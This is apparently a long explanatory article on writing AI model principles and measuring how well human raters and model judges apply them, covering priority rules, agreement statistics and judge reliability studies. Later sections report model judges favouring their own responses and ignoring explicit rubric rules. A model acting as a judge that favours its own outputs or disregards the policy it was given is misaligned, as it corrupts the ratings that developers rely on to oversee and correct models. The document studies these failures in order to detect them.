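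Ranking one principle strictly above another therefore works best when the higher principle has a clear boundary and breaking it would be serious. A model either accepts a shutdown or doesn't, and no gain in helpfulness is likely to make up for refusing. Anthropic's hard constraints on Claude work in a similar way. For matters of degree, such as care and restraint, an exception for a particular kind of case does less damage than a general ranking.

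The human ratings don't follow a strict order. Buyl and colleagues found no absolute principle in them, and the priority vote matched human choices no better than simple counting did. This is a good reason not to use a strict order to predict what people like, but a developer may still want human control to come first, even if raters don't rank it first.

To rank principles or write exceptions to them, a developer also has to know which ones conflict. Anthropic reports that participants in its Fellows program and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between competing principles, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in model specs. Because they designed the scenarios to cause trouble, the number of problems they found doesn't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. But the project gives developers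 many cases to settle in advance.

### Weighing principles against each other

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that principles, unlike rules, have weight. A rule either applies or it doesn't, but a principle can apply to a case and still be outweighed by a stronger one. Moral philosophers have a similar idea of balancing. A rater who weighs principles asks how much better or worse each response is under each one. One sentence of warning might show a good deal of care and make a response only slightly less respectful, while a fifth paragraph of warning would add almost no care and make it much less respectful.

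Weighing principles this way handles the resignation request better than a strict order does, but it is harder for raters, who have to judge the size of each difference as well as its direction. Two raters who agree on both may still give care different weight. Model judges that read a whole list and give a single verdict already weigh principles this way, and nobody can see the weights they use.

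A developer can see how raters weigh principles by asking them to record which response each principle favours before they give an overall verdict. The developer can then compare raters on principle supremacy, which is how often one principle prevails when it conflicts with another. If one rater sides with care over respect in 90% of conflicts between them and another does so in 20%, the developer knows to settle how raters should weigh those two principles. The developer should look at the cases before setting a target rate, because the first rater may have seen more users in danger.

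### Drawing one principle at random

Anthropic's 2022 method, with its random draw of one principle per comparison, left conflicting verdicts to blend in the reward model. The blend depends on how many principles favour each response. A principle that appears in three slightly different wordings has three chances of being drawn, so it has three times the weight of a principle that appears once, even if nobody intended this. Irrelevant principles cause a larger problem, because the judge had to choose A or B whatever it drew. Suppose that $k_B$ of $k$ principles favour response B, that $k_0$ favour neither, and that the judge would choose B with probability $q$ when the principle gives it no help. The chance that it chooses B is

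$$P(B) = \frac{k_B + q\,k_0}{k}$$

Suppose a judge compares A and B using one principle drawn at random from 16, of which three favour A, one favours B and 12 have no bearing on the case. If the judge's prior opinion leads it to choose B 90% of the time when the principle is irrelevant, B wins with probability $(1 + 0.9 \times 12)/16$, or about 74%, even though the relevant principles favour A by three to one.

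Anthropic's principles and prompts both centred on harm, so far fewer than 12 of the 16 principles would usually have been irrelevant. The risk of drawing an irrelevant principle is greater with a varied list like that of Buyl and colleagues, where every principle was neutral more often than not. Random draws are reasonable for a short list of overlapping principles, but with a long and varied list the judge needs a way to reject the principle it has drawn.

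### Recording "no answer"

A "no answer" option lets a rater report that a principle doesn't favour either response. Applying principles in a fixed order of priority works only if raters have this option. If they must always say which of two pasta recipes is safer, and safety comes first, their guess about safety will decide every comparison of recipes.

Raters also need a "no answer" option for the overall verdict, and they should record whether they chose it because no principle applies or because the principles conflict and the text doesn't rank them. If no principle applies, as with the two ways of signing a letter, the developer can leave the comparison out of training, or decide that the difference matters and write a principle about it. In a conflict, the developer has to make a ruling.

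Deciding that a principle doesn't apply is itself a judgement. In *Open Problems*, two models agreed 83% of the time on whether a principle was relevant to a comparison. They would have agreed about 76% of the time even if each had marked 14% of comparisons as relevant at random.

Models may also choose a response when "no answer" would be more accurate. *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*, from Harvard's Ash Center, reports that leading models describe themselves as conflicted over hard ethical trade-offs but then choose decisively. A developer who trains only on the final choice loses any sign of that conflict.

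Raters can also decline to answer too often. Discretion arbitrariness leaves out every comparison on which the rater has no preference, so a rater can improve their score by declining all the difficult ones. A developer who uses the measure should report how often each rater declined, and check some of those cases to see whether the principles really gave no answer.

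## Measuring how far raters agree

Once the principles and examples are written, a developer can give several raters the same responses and count how often their verdicts match. The count can mislead, because two raters who approve nearly everything will match most of the time whatever the text requires. Some measures of agreement account for this by estimating how often the raters would have matched by chance, though the entropy that He and colleagues used to compare wordings does not.

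### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters check 100 responses against a principle and mark each one "complies" or "violates":

| | Rater 2: complies | Rater 2: violates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: complies** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Rater 1: violates** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Raw agreement, $p_o$, is the share of responses on which the verdicts match, here 84%. But each rater says "complies" 88% of the time. If they handed out their verdicts at random at that rate, both would say "complies" on 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of responses and "violates" on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%. The expected agreement, $p_e$, is the sum of the two, or 78.9% before rounding. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

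$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.789}{1 - 0.789} \approx 0.24$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can be negative.

Kappa is so far below 84% because violations are rare. Most of the matches are on responses that neither rater flagged. Each rater flagged 12 responses, but only four were the same, so when one rater flags a response, the other agrees a third of the time. If the raters had matched on 42 compliant responses and 42 violations, with the same 16 disagreements, expected agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68. A third rater who marked everything "complies" without reading it would match Rater 1 on 88 responses, four more than Rater 2 did, but would get a kappa of 0.

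A developer who wants to catch violations should therefore look at kappa. Raw agreement is still useful for estimating how often two ratings in the training data will contradict each other. It's best to report both with the full table, since kappa depends on how common violations are and may rise simply because someone added more of them to the sample. For the same reason, there is no good universal pass mark. On a popular scale from 1977, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair", but Landis and Koch, the statisticians who proposed it, offered no evidence for the cut-offs.

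### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have judged the same responses. Rating projects often have dozens of raters who each see only some of the responses, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle this. It uses every response that at least two people rated:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the responses. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.16. The two raters gave 200 verdicts between them, 176 "complies" and 24 "violates", and two verdicts drawn at random from that pool would differ 21.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.212, or about 0.25.

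Alpha also works with rating scales. If raters score responses from 1 to 5, a developer can weight each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores, so that a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

Kappa and alpha were almost equal in the example because the raters were equally strict. Suppose instead that Rater 1 flags only four responses, while Rater 2 flags those four and 16 others. Raw agreement is still 84%, but kappa rises to 0.29 because raters who differ in strictness would match less often by chance. Alpha remains at 0.25 because it pools the verdicts without regard to who gave them. Alpha is the better choice when raters are supposed to be interchangeable, as they are when all their verdicts train one reward model. Social scientists commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667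 and 0.8.

### How closely model judges match people

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons that human experts had already judged, the models matched the experts 79–85% of the time. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.38 to 0.51, about 34 to 41 points below the raw agreement rates.

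The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance probably explains only part of it. They put expected chance agreement at about one in three, because a verdict can be A, B or a tie. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. A more likely explanation is that the raw figure leaves out every comparison the experts called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, where one response is always the right choice, the gap averaged only about 10 points. Anyone comparing published agreement figures should check how each treats ties and "no answer" verdicts.

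A judge's rank also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which records preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong.

Developers often check a judge by running it again on the same material. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had alphas of 0.992 and 0.988 across repeated runs, yet both were strongly biased towards one position on the page. Each pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen was 19 percentage points away from an even split and Gemini was 12.5 points away. Repeated runs can miss this bias because a judge that always picked the first response would repeat itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues also ran every model at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so high repeatability was to be expected. Position bias was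 far smaller in some stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.4 points.

A more demanding test is whether verdicts stay the same after trivial changes to the instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, add typos, line breaks or synonyms to a judge's prompt and estimate how much its measurements change. They compare a judge with people only if it passes this stage, because a judge can match human scores overall without measuring consistently. A developer could make the same changes to the wording of a principle, since a judge whose verdict changes when a line break is added is responding to something other than the meaning.

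### Two people reading one policy

People who work from the same document can disagree a good deal too. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied AI agents that handled requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Each business had a written policy on which bookings or orders an agent could change. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of these conversations without seeing any automatic scores:

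| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Was it right to change, or not change, the data? | 75.0% | 0.477 | 0.526 |
| Did it comply with the policy? (first attempt) | 65.0% | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Did it comply with the policy? (second attempt) | 74.2% | 0.306 | 0.595 |

The raters met to discuss their criteria between their two attempts at the compliance question. They decided to judge compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation, so an agent that corrected its own mistake would pass. They then labelled all 120 conversations again, separately. Their disagreements fell from 42 to 31, but kappa did not improve. Both raters now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63% and cancelled out the gain.

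The results of the meeting look much more favourable under Gwet's AC1, shown in the last column. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the raters' average rate of "yes" answers. This estimate falls as verdicts concentrate in one category, whereas kappa's rises. For the earlier table of 100 responses, AC1 is about 0.80 and kappa 0.24. Whether a revision appears to have worked can therefore depend on the statistic used, and Im sensibly decided before the study began to report both.

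The meeting settled whether a corrected mistake counts as a violation. But the answer also made the standard easier to meet, as rewriting the rule on torture had done, which may explain some of the extra agreement. The sample is too small to say much more. With 120 conversations, a kappa near 0.3 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, and both raters worked for the same company. The results still support Im's conclusion that policy compliance was comparatively hard to agree on.

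The same imbalance affected the automatic evaluators. After the two raters resolved their remaining differences, Im estimated how well four evaluators would match the final compliance labels across all 2,160 conversations in the study. They scored between 60% and 67%, below the 69% that a rule calling every conversation compliant would have scored.

### Replacing the judge

A developer may replace a model judge several times in a year. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the responses fixed and changed only the judge. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model they tried gave the reference answer 46% of the time, the next size up 62%, and the largest 68%. But on PandaLM, a broader set, the figure was 78% for the smallest model and 77% for the largest. Successive releases of another company's model, MiniMax,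 never differed by more than 2.2 points, but the latest one still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the responses.

When a developer upgrades the judge that scores its model, the score may rise even if the model hasn't improved. The developer can check for this by having the old and new judges rate the same earlier responses.

The problem persists with recent judges. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The judges' median kappa with the human votes was 0.22. Ranking the nine compared models by each judge's verdicts gave correlations with the human ranking from 0.17 to 0.89. The kappa is low partly because the judges could declare ties but the sample included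 no human ties, so every tie counted as a disagreement. The voters also had no written principle to apply, so the figure measures how well the judges predict taste, not how well they follow a text.

Using several AI judges helps less than it would if they made their mistakes independently. If five independent judges were each right 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time. But Yang and colleagues found that errors in repeated votes from a single Qwen3 model had a correlation of at least 0.94 on LLMBar, which makes five votes barely better than one. Judges from different companies also tend to disagree with people on the same comparisons. In Han and Kim's data, three judges from three companies all opposed the human vote in 15.8% of the comparisons where none of them declared a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. The judges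 could share a bias, but each comparison had only one human vote, and some of those votes may have been careless ones that any sensible judge would oppose.

### Whether the guidelines ask for the rater's own view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, under which raters give their own view, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they apply one view set out in the guidelines. A kappa of 0.2 is a problem for a prescriptive project but a useful finding for a descriptive one.

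Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to record. If half the raters find a paragraph of warnings patronising and half don't, a majority vote would hide a real difference of opinion. However, the researcher can't easily tell a sincere minority view from a mistake. Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the text or that the text is inadequate, and the developer needs to find out which. A majority vote is easier to defend here because it can remove occasional mistakes, but it won't fix an unclear guideline.

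Röttger and colleagues tested the distinction on 200 Twitter posts, which people labelled as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech and received detailed guidelines. The remaining group answered that same question with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, gave these results:

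| What the group received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| The criteria question and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The criteria question and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Without the detailed guidelines, telling people to apply criteria made no visible difference. Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters giving personal views, and the posts that raters disagreed about did not differ systematically between the two groups. The researchers infer that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own opinions. A principle such as "show care for the user without being paternalistic" is at least as brief as a short definition, so a developer who gives raters only the principle may be collecting their personal views while believing that the ratings apply it.

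Many rating projects mix the two approaches. Anthropic's early crowdworkers, for example, judged which of two responses was more harmful largely by their own idea of harm. Röttger and colleagues warn that such data neither captures a range of beliefs properly nor reflects one belief applied consistently. A developer could keep the two approaches separate by first asking people for their own views on the resignation letters, then using the results to decide what the principle should require, and only then asking raters to apply it.

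### Agreement and its causes

Kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from shared opinion. If two raters use both verdicts and agree on every response, kappa is 1 whether they followed the principle or ignored it and shared a habit, such as preferring longer responses.

Asking raters for their reasons helps separate these explanations. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters don't usually record which guideline they relied on, so the link between guideline and label is lost. It proposes collecting the guideline along with the label. A rater can still decide first and find a guideline to cite afterwards. This may have happened with the moderation models, since new definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions.

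Finding the cause requires a comparison in which the text changes, such as the one between the three groups of Twitter raters. Im made such a comparison with a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which assessed the agents' conversations with and without the policy document. Its estimated agreement with the final human labels on policy compliance was 67.1% with the policy and 67.2% without it.

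## Evidence that raters follow their prior opinions

In Im's study, the policy document probably added little to the model judge's accuracy. Raters who don't rely on a text must rely on something else, and several studies have measured the prior opinions of people and models. Most of these studies gave raters little or no text to follow. They show that prior opinions affect ratings, but it is harder to show that an opinion has overridden a clear instruction.

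### Choosing raters who already agree

Developers' choices about whom to hire and what to ask can build a shared opinion into the ratings before anyone judges a response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic asked its early crowdworkers to pick the more helpful and honest of two responses or, in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what those words meant, and hoped that a wide range of views would be as valuable as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

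About 20 workers produced some 80% of the data, so the ratings came from a narrower range of people than the word "crowd" suggests. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They didn't select for agreement. When they later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples, the two matched about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They suspected that these examples were harder than usual, but a model trained on the ratings was still learning a conception of harm that its developers only partly shared.

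OpenAI selected contractors for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained on human rankings, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text and rank responses, then compared the results with the researchers' own answers. They used a cutoff of roughly 75% agreement on each task but applied it loosely. They also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts and asked candidates which cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech for.

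If the test had included the two resignation letters and the researchers had preferred the one without warnings, candidates who liked the warnings would have lost marks. The remaining team would then have tended to agree with the researchers before anyone wrote a principle about paternalism. If the ratings later matched the developer's intentions, the developer might credit the instructions for agreement that came from hiring. The effect at OpenAI was probably modest, since the contractors who skipped the screening agreed with one another slightly more often than those who passed it.

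OpenAI's instructions also left room for personal preference. They explained how to weigh helpfulness against truth and harm, but for borderline cases they told contractors to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task. A contractor who followed this instruction honestly was reporting a prior opinion.

### Attitudes and toxicity ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured how well raters' beliefs predict their ratings. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five used African American English without being hostile, and five merely contained swearwords. The participants then answered questions about their politics, attitudes to free speech and hate speech, and beliefs about race.

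Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to give the anti-Black posts lower racism ratings. The correlation was −0.57, which means the two scores share about a third of their variation. Raters who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to give higher ratings (0.53), and those who more strongly supported unrestricted offensive speech tended to give lower ones (−0.47). Race itself mattered less. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

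How strict raters were depended partly on the kind of post. People who scored higher for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist but the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (0.09). Traditionalists rated swearing more harshly (0.25). A developer who corrected for each rater's overall severity would therefore leave most of these differences in the data.

The associations were weaker in a follow-up that was more like an ordinary rating project, with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs still tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, with a coefficient of −0.19 in a model that allowed for differences between individual raters. Some weakening is unsurprising, because the follow-up measured each attitude with a single question and analysed individual ratings, which are noisier than averages over five posts.

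Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for perceptions and didn't define toxicity, so their results show how raters judge without a written definition. A good definition might have left much less room for raters' own opinions, as the detailed guidelines did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. But Sap and colleagues point out that some datasets still show a bias against African American English even though their raters received detailed definitions. A more direct example of raters disregarding a text is Cisco's annotators, who often declined to flag piracy although their document listed it as a crime.

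Combining ratings from a diverse group doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that safety labels from raters of different demographic groups contradicted one another, and that the usual ways of merging the labels kept the contradictions while erasing differences between the groups.

### Attitudes in a task with right answers

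Opinions unsurprisingly affect toxicity ratings, because toxicity is partly a matter of opinion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) instead used a task with objective answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors into some. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

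People who viewed AI more favourably let more errors through and were less accurate overall, although sceptics rejected more correct figures. The association with accuracy remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers also randomly varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, whether participants had to supply the correct value when they rejected a figure, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus. In the full analysis, none of these changed accuracy.

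Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of AI enthusiasts may explain the difference. The attitude in question was also a liking for AI rather than an opinion about emissions. That liking affects how closely someone checks a suggestion, which matters to developers who have a model draft ratings for people to approve. Most participants had not taken the attitude survey, and they were about as accurate as the people who liked AI more. A developer who recruits without asking about attitudes may therefore get reviewers who trust the model too readily.

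Participants in the study also often overlooked written rules, even with the text in view. They caught 82% of the errors that were simple slips, such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the tutorial, which also appeared at the bottom of every screen. The study used only ten tables, so this gap may partly reflect the difficulty of particular tables.

### How much instructions change a model judge

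A model judge given the full text of a written principle may still reach the verdict it would have reached without it. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying how much judges were told. It used eight datasets of human-scored text, covering 34 criteria from fluency to logical correctness. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. Another added the name of the criterion, and the most detailed one also defined the criterion and described what each score meant.

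The researchers also tried a measure that uses no instructions at all. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. If the model assigns probability $p_t$ to each successive word or word fragment of a response, given everything before it, then for a response of $T$ fragments

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

A model that gave every fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and less predictable text scores higher. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with the human ones, averaged over the criteria:

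| Judge | Perplexity | "Quality" only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.33 | – | – | 0.27 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but the full rubric added almost nothing more and made Phi-3 worse. Murugadoss and colleagues found that detailed rubrics helped by at most 4% overall, though the smallest Llama gained more. On criteria for writing quality, perplexity matched human ratings better than prompting did (0.51 against 0.44). The perplexity of Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade with rubrics, also matched human ratings better than its scores did.

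A judge could produce these results by ignoring the rubric, or by already sharing the human raters' idea of fluency, so that a definition adds nothing. Murugadoss and colleagues favour the second explanation for GPT-4. Detailed rubrics helped most with criteria about how engaging a text was, where a judge is less likely to guess what people had in mind. The study can't show which explanation is right because it didn't include instructions designed to contradict the judge's own view, which the researchers left for future work.

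Correlation with human scores is also an imperfect test of whether a judge follows a rubric, since the human raters may not have followed it either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges and people differed in how they used top scores with absolute wording, such as "Entirely accurate". In one dataset, the human raters often gave the top score for factual accuracy, while one judge seldom did. If the answers contained small mistakes, the judge followed the wording more closely than the raters did.

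### Whether verdicts follow from a judge's own scores

Another approach is to compare a judge's overall verdict with its scores on the separate criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four models compare pairs of responses for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. For comparison $i$, let $f_{ij}$ be the score on criterion $j$ and $o_i$ the overall score. The researchers looked for the weights $\beta_j$ that best predict the overall score:

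$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

Here $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted score, $\bar{o}$ is the average score and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. $R^2$ is 1 if the criteria predict every verdict exactly and 0 if they predict no better than the average score does. The researchers also fitted a version with squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judge combined criteria in a more complicated way. They call the higher of the two $R^2$ values "schematic adherence".

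The criteria left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For QwQ-32B, the figure was 52% when the model reasoned before answering and about 60% when it didn't. The figure was highest for DeepSeek-R1-32B, at 71% with reasoning and around 90% without. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric they were given.

A low $R^2$ doesn't show that the judge replaced the rubric with its own opinion. Random errors also lower it. If they contribute as much variation to the overall verdict as the criteria do, $R^2$ falls to 0.5 even if the judge has no opinion of its own. The instructions also asked judges to reconsider the weight of each criterion for every task, and a single set of weights would poorly fit the verdicts of a judge that did this. The researchers' program also recorded a tie whenever it couldn't read a score, which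 happened in 13–17% of DeepSeek's judgements in the two main sets without reasoning, but in fewer than one in a thousand of GPT-4o mini's.

A high $R^2$ is also inconclusive, because a judge may like one response and score it well on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Suppose this general liking has a variance of 1, and each criterion score and the overall verdict equal the liking plus independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The five criteria would then predict the verdict with an $R^2$ of 0.89, although the judge never considered any of them separately. The criterion scores would also correlate with one another at 0.91.

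Feuer and colleagues did find correlations like this, above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. A halo effect could explain them, but so could the wide range of models that wrote the responses, from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers were probably poor on nearly every criterion. Scoring all the criteria in a single pass may also have contributed. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies interference between criteria as a problem when a judge scores several together. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score criteria one at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

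Human raters' scores show a similar pattern. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which human raters scored responses on separate criteria and also gave an overall preference. They predicted that a rater would prefer a response that scored higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. This prediction was wrong 0.6% of the time when they used the rater's own criterion scores, and 28.8% of the time when they used the average scores of other raters on the same 2,707 comparisons.

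So the raters disagreed about how well each response met the criteria, but they hardly differed in the verdicts they drew from clear-cut scores. They may have judged each criterion sincerely and then added up the results, or they may equally have decided which response they liked and filled in the criteria to match. The scores would look the same either way, so even perfect consistency between scores and verdict is weak evidence that the rubric produced the verdict.

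### Rules that go against a judge's habits

Both of these studies of models used judges that are now old. More recent work has tested judges in cases where following the text means departing from what they would otherwise do, and the results depend heavily on the kind of departure.

Pan, Xia and colleagues gave judges a rule that few people would apply by instinct. A response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on at least one criterion, the judge must call the comparison undetermined, and the rule explicitly forbids deciding by how many criteria each response wins. The researchers supplied the correct criterion scores, so the judges had no text to interpret.

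Six open models that answered without reasoning made no mistakes when one response won outright or the two were equal. But they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, depending on the model. In 577 instances, a model chose the same response even after the researchers swapped the order, and it was always the response that won on more criteria. The models evidently tended to count criteria, and did so despite a plain prohibition. With reasoning switched on, three models, including two of the original six, broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements.

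This is good evidence that current judges can suppress a habit when the rule is explicit and the facts are settled. They do less well with real text. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts where the rubric didn't say how to trade one criterion against another, GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, named a winner without stating which trade-off it had assumed. Even with the strict rule, it named a winner in 16 of 45 cases where four human raters had all seen a conflict, and one open model did so in 25 of 29. The judges had to score these responses themselves, so they may have applied the rule correctly to scores that differed from the human ones. The developer would get an unwanted verdict whether a judge broke the rule or scored the responses differently, and a judge's prior opinion could affect its scores without the judge breaking the rule.

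Reversing a criterion is a harsher test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test of health advice, and had a small model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge should then have reversed its verdicts, but it did so for only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. If "advises seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors fails both, so the judge is right to keep its verdict. But this could explain the whole result only if it were true of most of the pairs.

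*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) suggests that safety training may leave a judge almost certain that certain kinds of content are unsafe, so a policy that classes them as safe has little effect on its judgment. Suppose the judge starts out 99% sure that a response is unsafe and treats the policy as evidence that favours "safe" by ten to one. The odds fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, and the judge is still 91% sure. A judge that started at 60% would drop to 13% on the same evidence. If this account is right, replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral ones such as 1 and 2 should make judges follow the policy more closely, because safety training has not tied the neutral labels to particular kinds of content.

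*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that judges including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku changed their verdicts substantially, and in the right direction, when a strict policy replaced a lenient one. They also changed some verdicts when the researchers reworded a policy without altering its meaning. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

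These findings are compatible, because a judge can become stricter without changing its own standard of harm. It could rank responses from mild to severe by that standard and move the cutoff under a strict policy. A reversed criterion, or a policy that permits something the judge ranks as severe, requires it to change the ranking itself. Success with strict and lenient policies is therefore poor evidence that a judge would apply an unusual principle. A judge that tends to mark down warnings might accept fewer of them under a strict rule, and still mark down the warning that the developer wants for the user with the work visa.

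### Models that favour their own text

Model judges also tend to rate their own responses, or those of related models, more highly than other judges would. Researchers call this self-preference. It works like a prior opinion, since authorship isn't a criterion in any of the principles.

Language models used as judges can favour their own responses even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on instructions and programming problems where a computer can check whether a response meets each criterion. Among responses that failed a criterion, judges could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass their own. At that rate, a judge that wrongly passed 20% of other models' failures would pass more than 30% of its own. On HealthBench, where the criteria leave more to judgement, self-preference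 shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to change the order of leading models. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

Some of a model's apparent partiality toward its own answers may be incompetence. A model that miscounts words while writing will probably miscount them while checking, so it will pass its own overlong answer by mistake. The judge's belief about who wrote a text also seems to matter. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the judge's own or as someone else's biases verdicts in both directions.

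Familiarity may underlie LLM judges' preference for their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that researchers have linked this self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to which model wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this link fits the finding that perplexity alone can predict human scores for writing about as well as a prompted judge can.

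Hiding the author's name or using a judge from another company would then only partly solve the problem. In the constitutional AI procedure, both responses come from the same model, so the judge can't favour one because of who wrote it. It can still favour the one that is phrased more predictably. If it does so thousands of times, the reward model will learn to reward conventional phrasing, even though the principle concerned only harm.

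## Testing whether ratings follow the principle or the prior, and what to change

A developer can find out what drives the ratings by changing the principle, the raters or the cases and seeing which verdicts change. Changing the principle first makes sense because it requires no special raters or newly written cases.

### Rating without the principle

Before showing raters the principle, the developer asks which response they prefer. This records each rater's prior opinion, which some of the later tests need. If eight of ten raters first prefer the resignation letter with warnings, and the same eight choose it after reading the principle, the principle probably had little effect on their choices.

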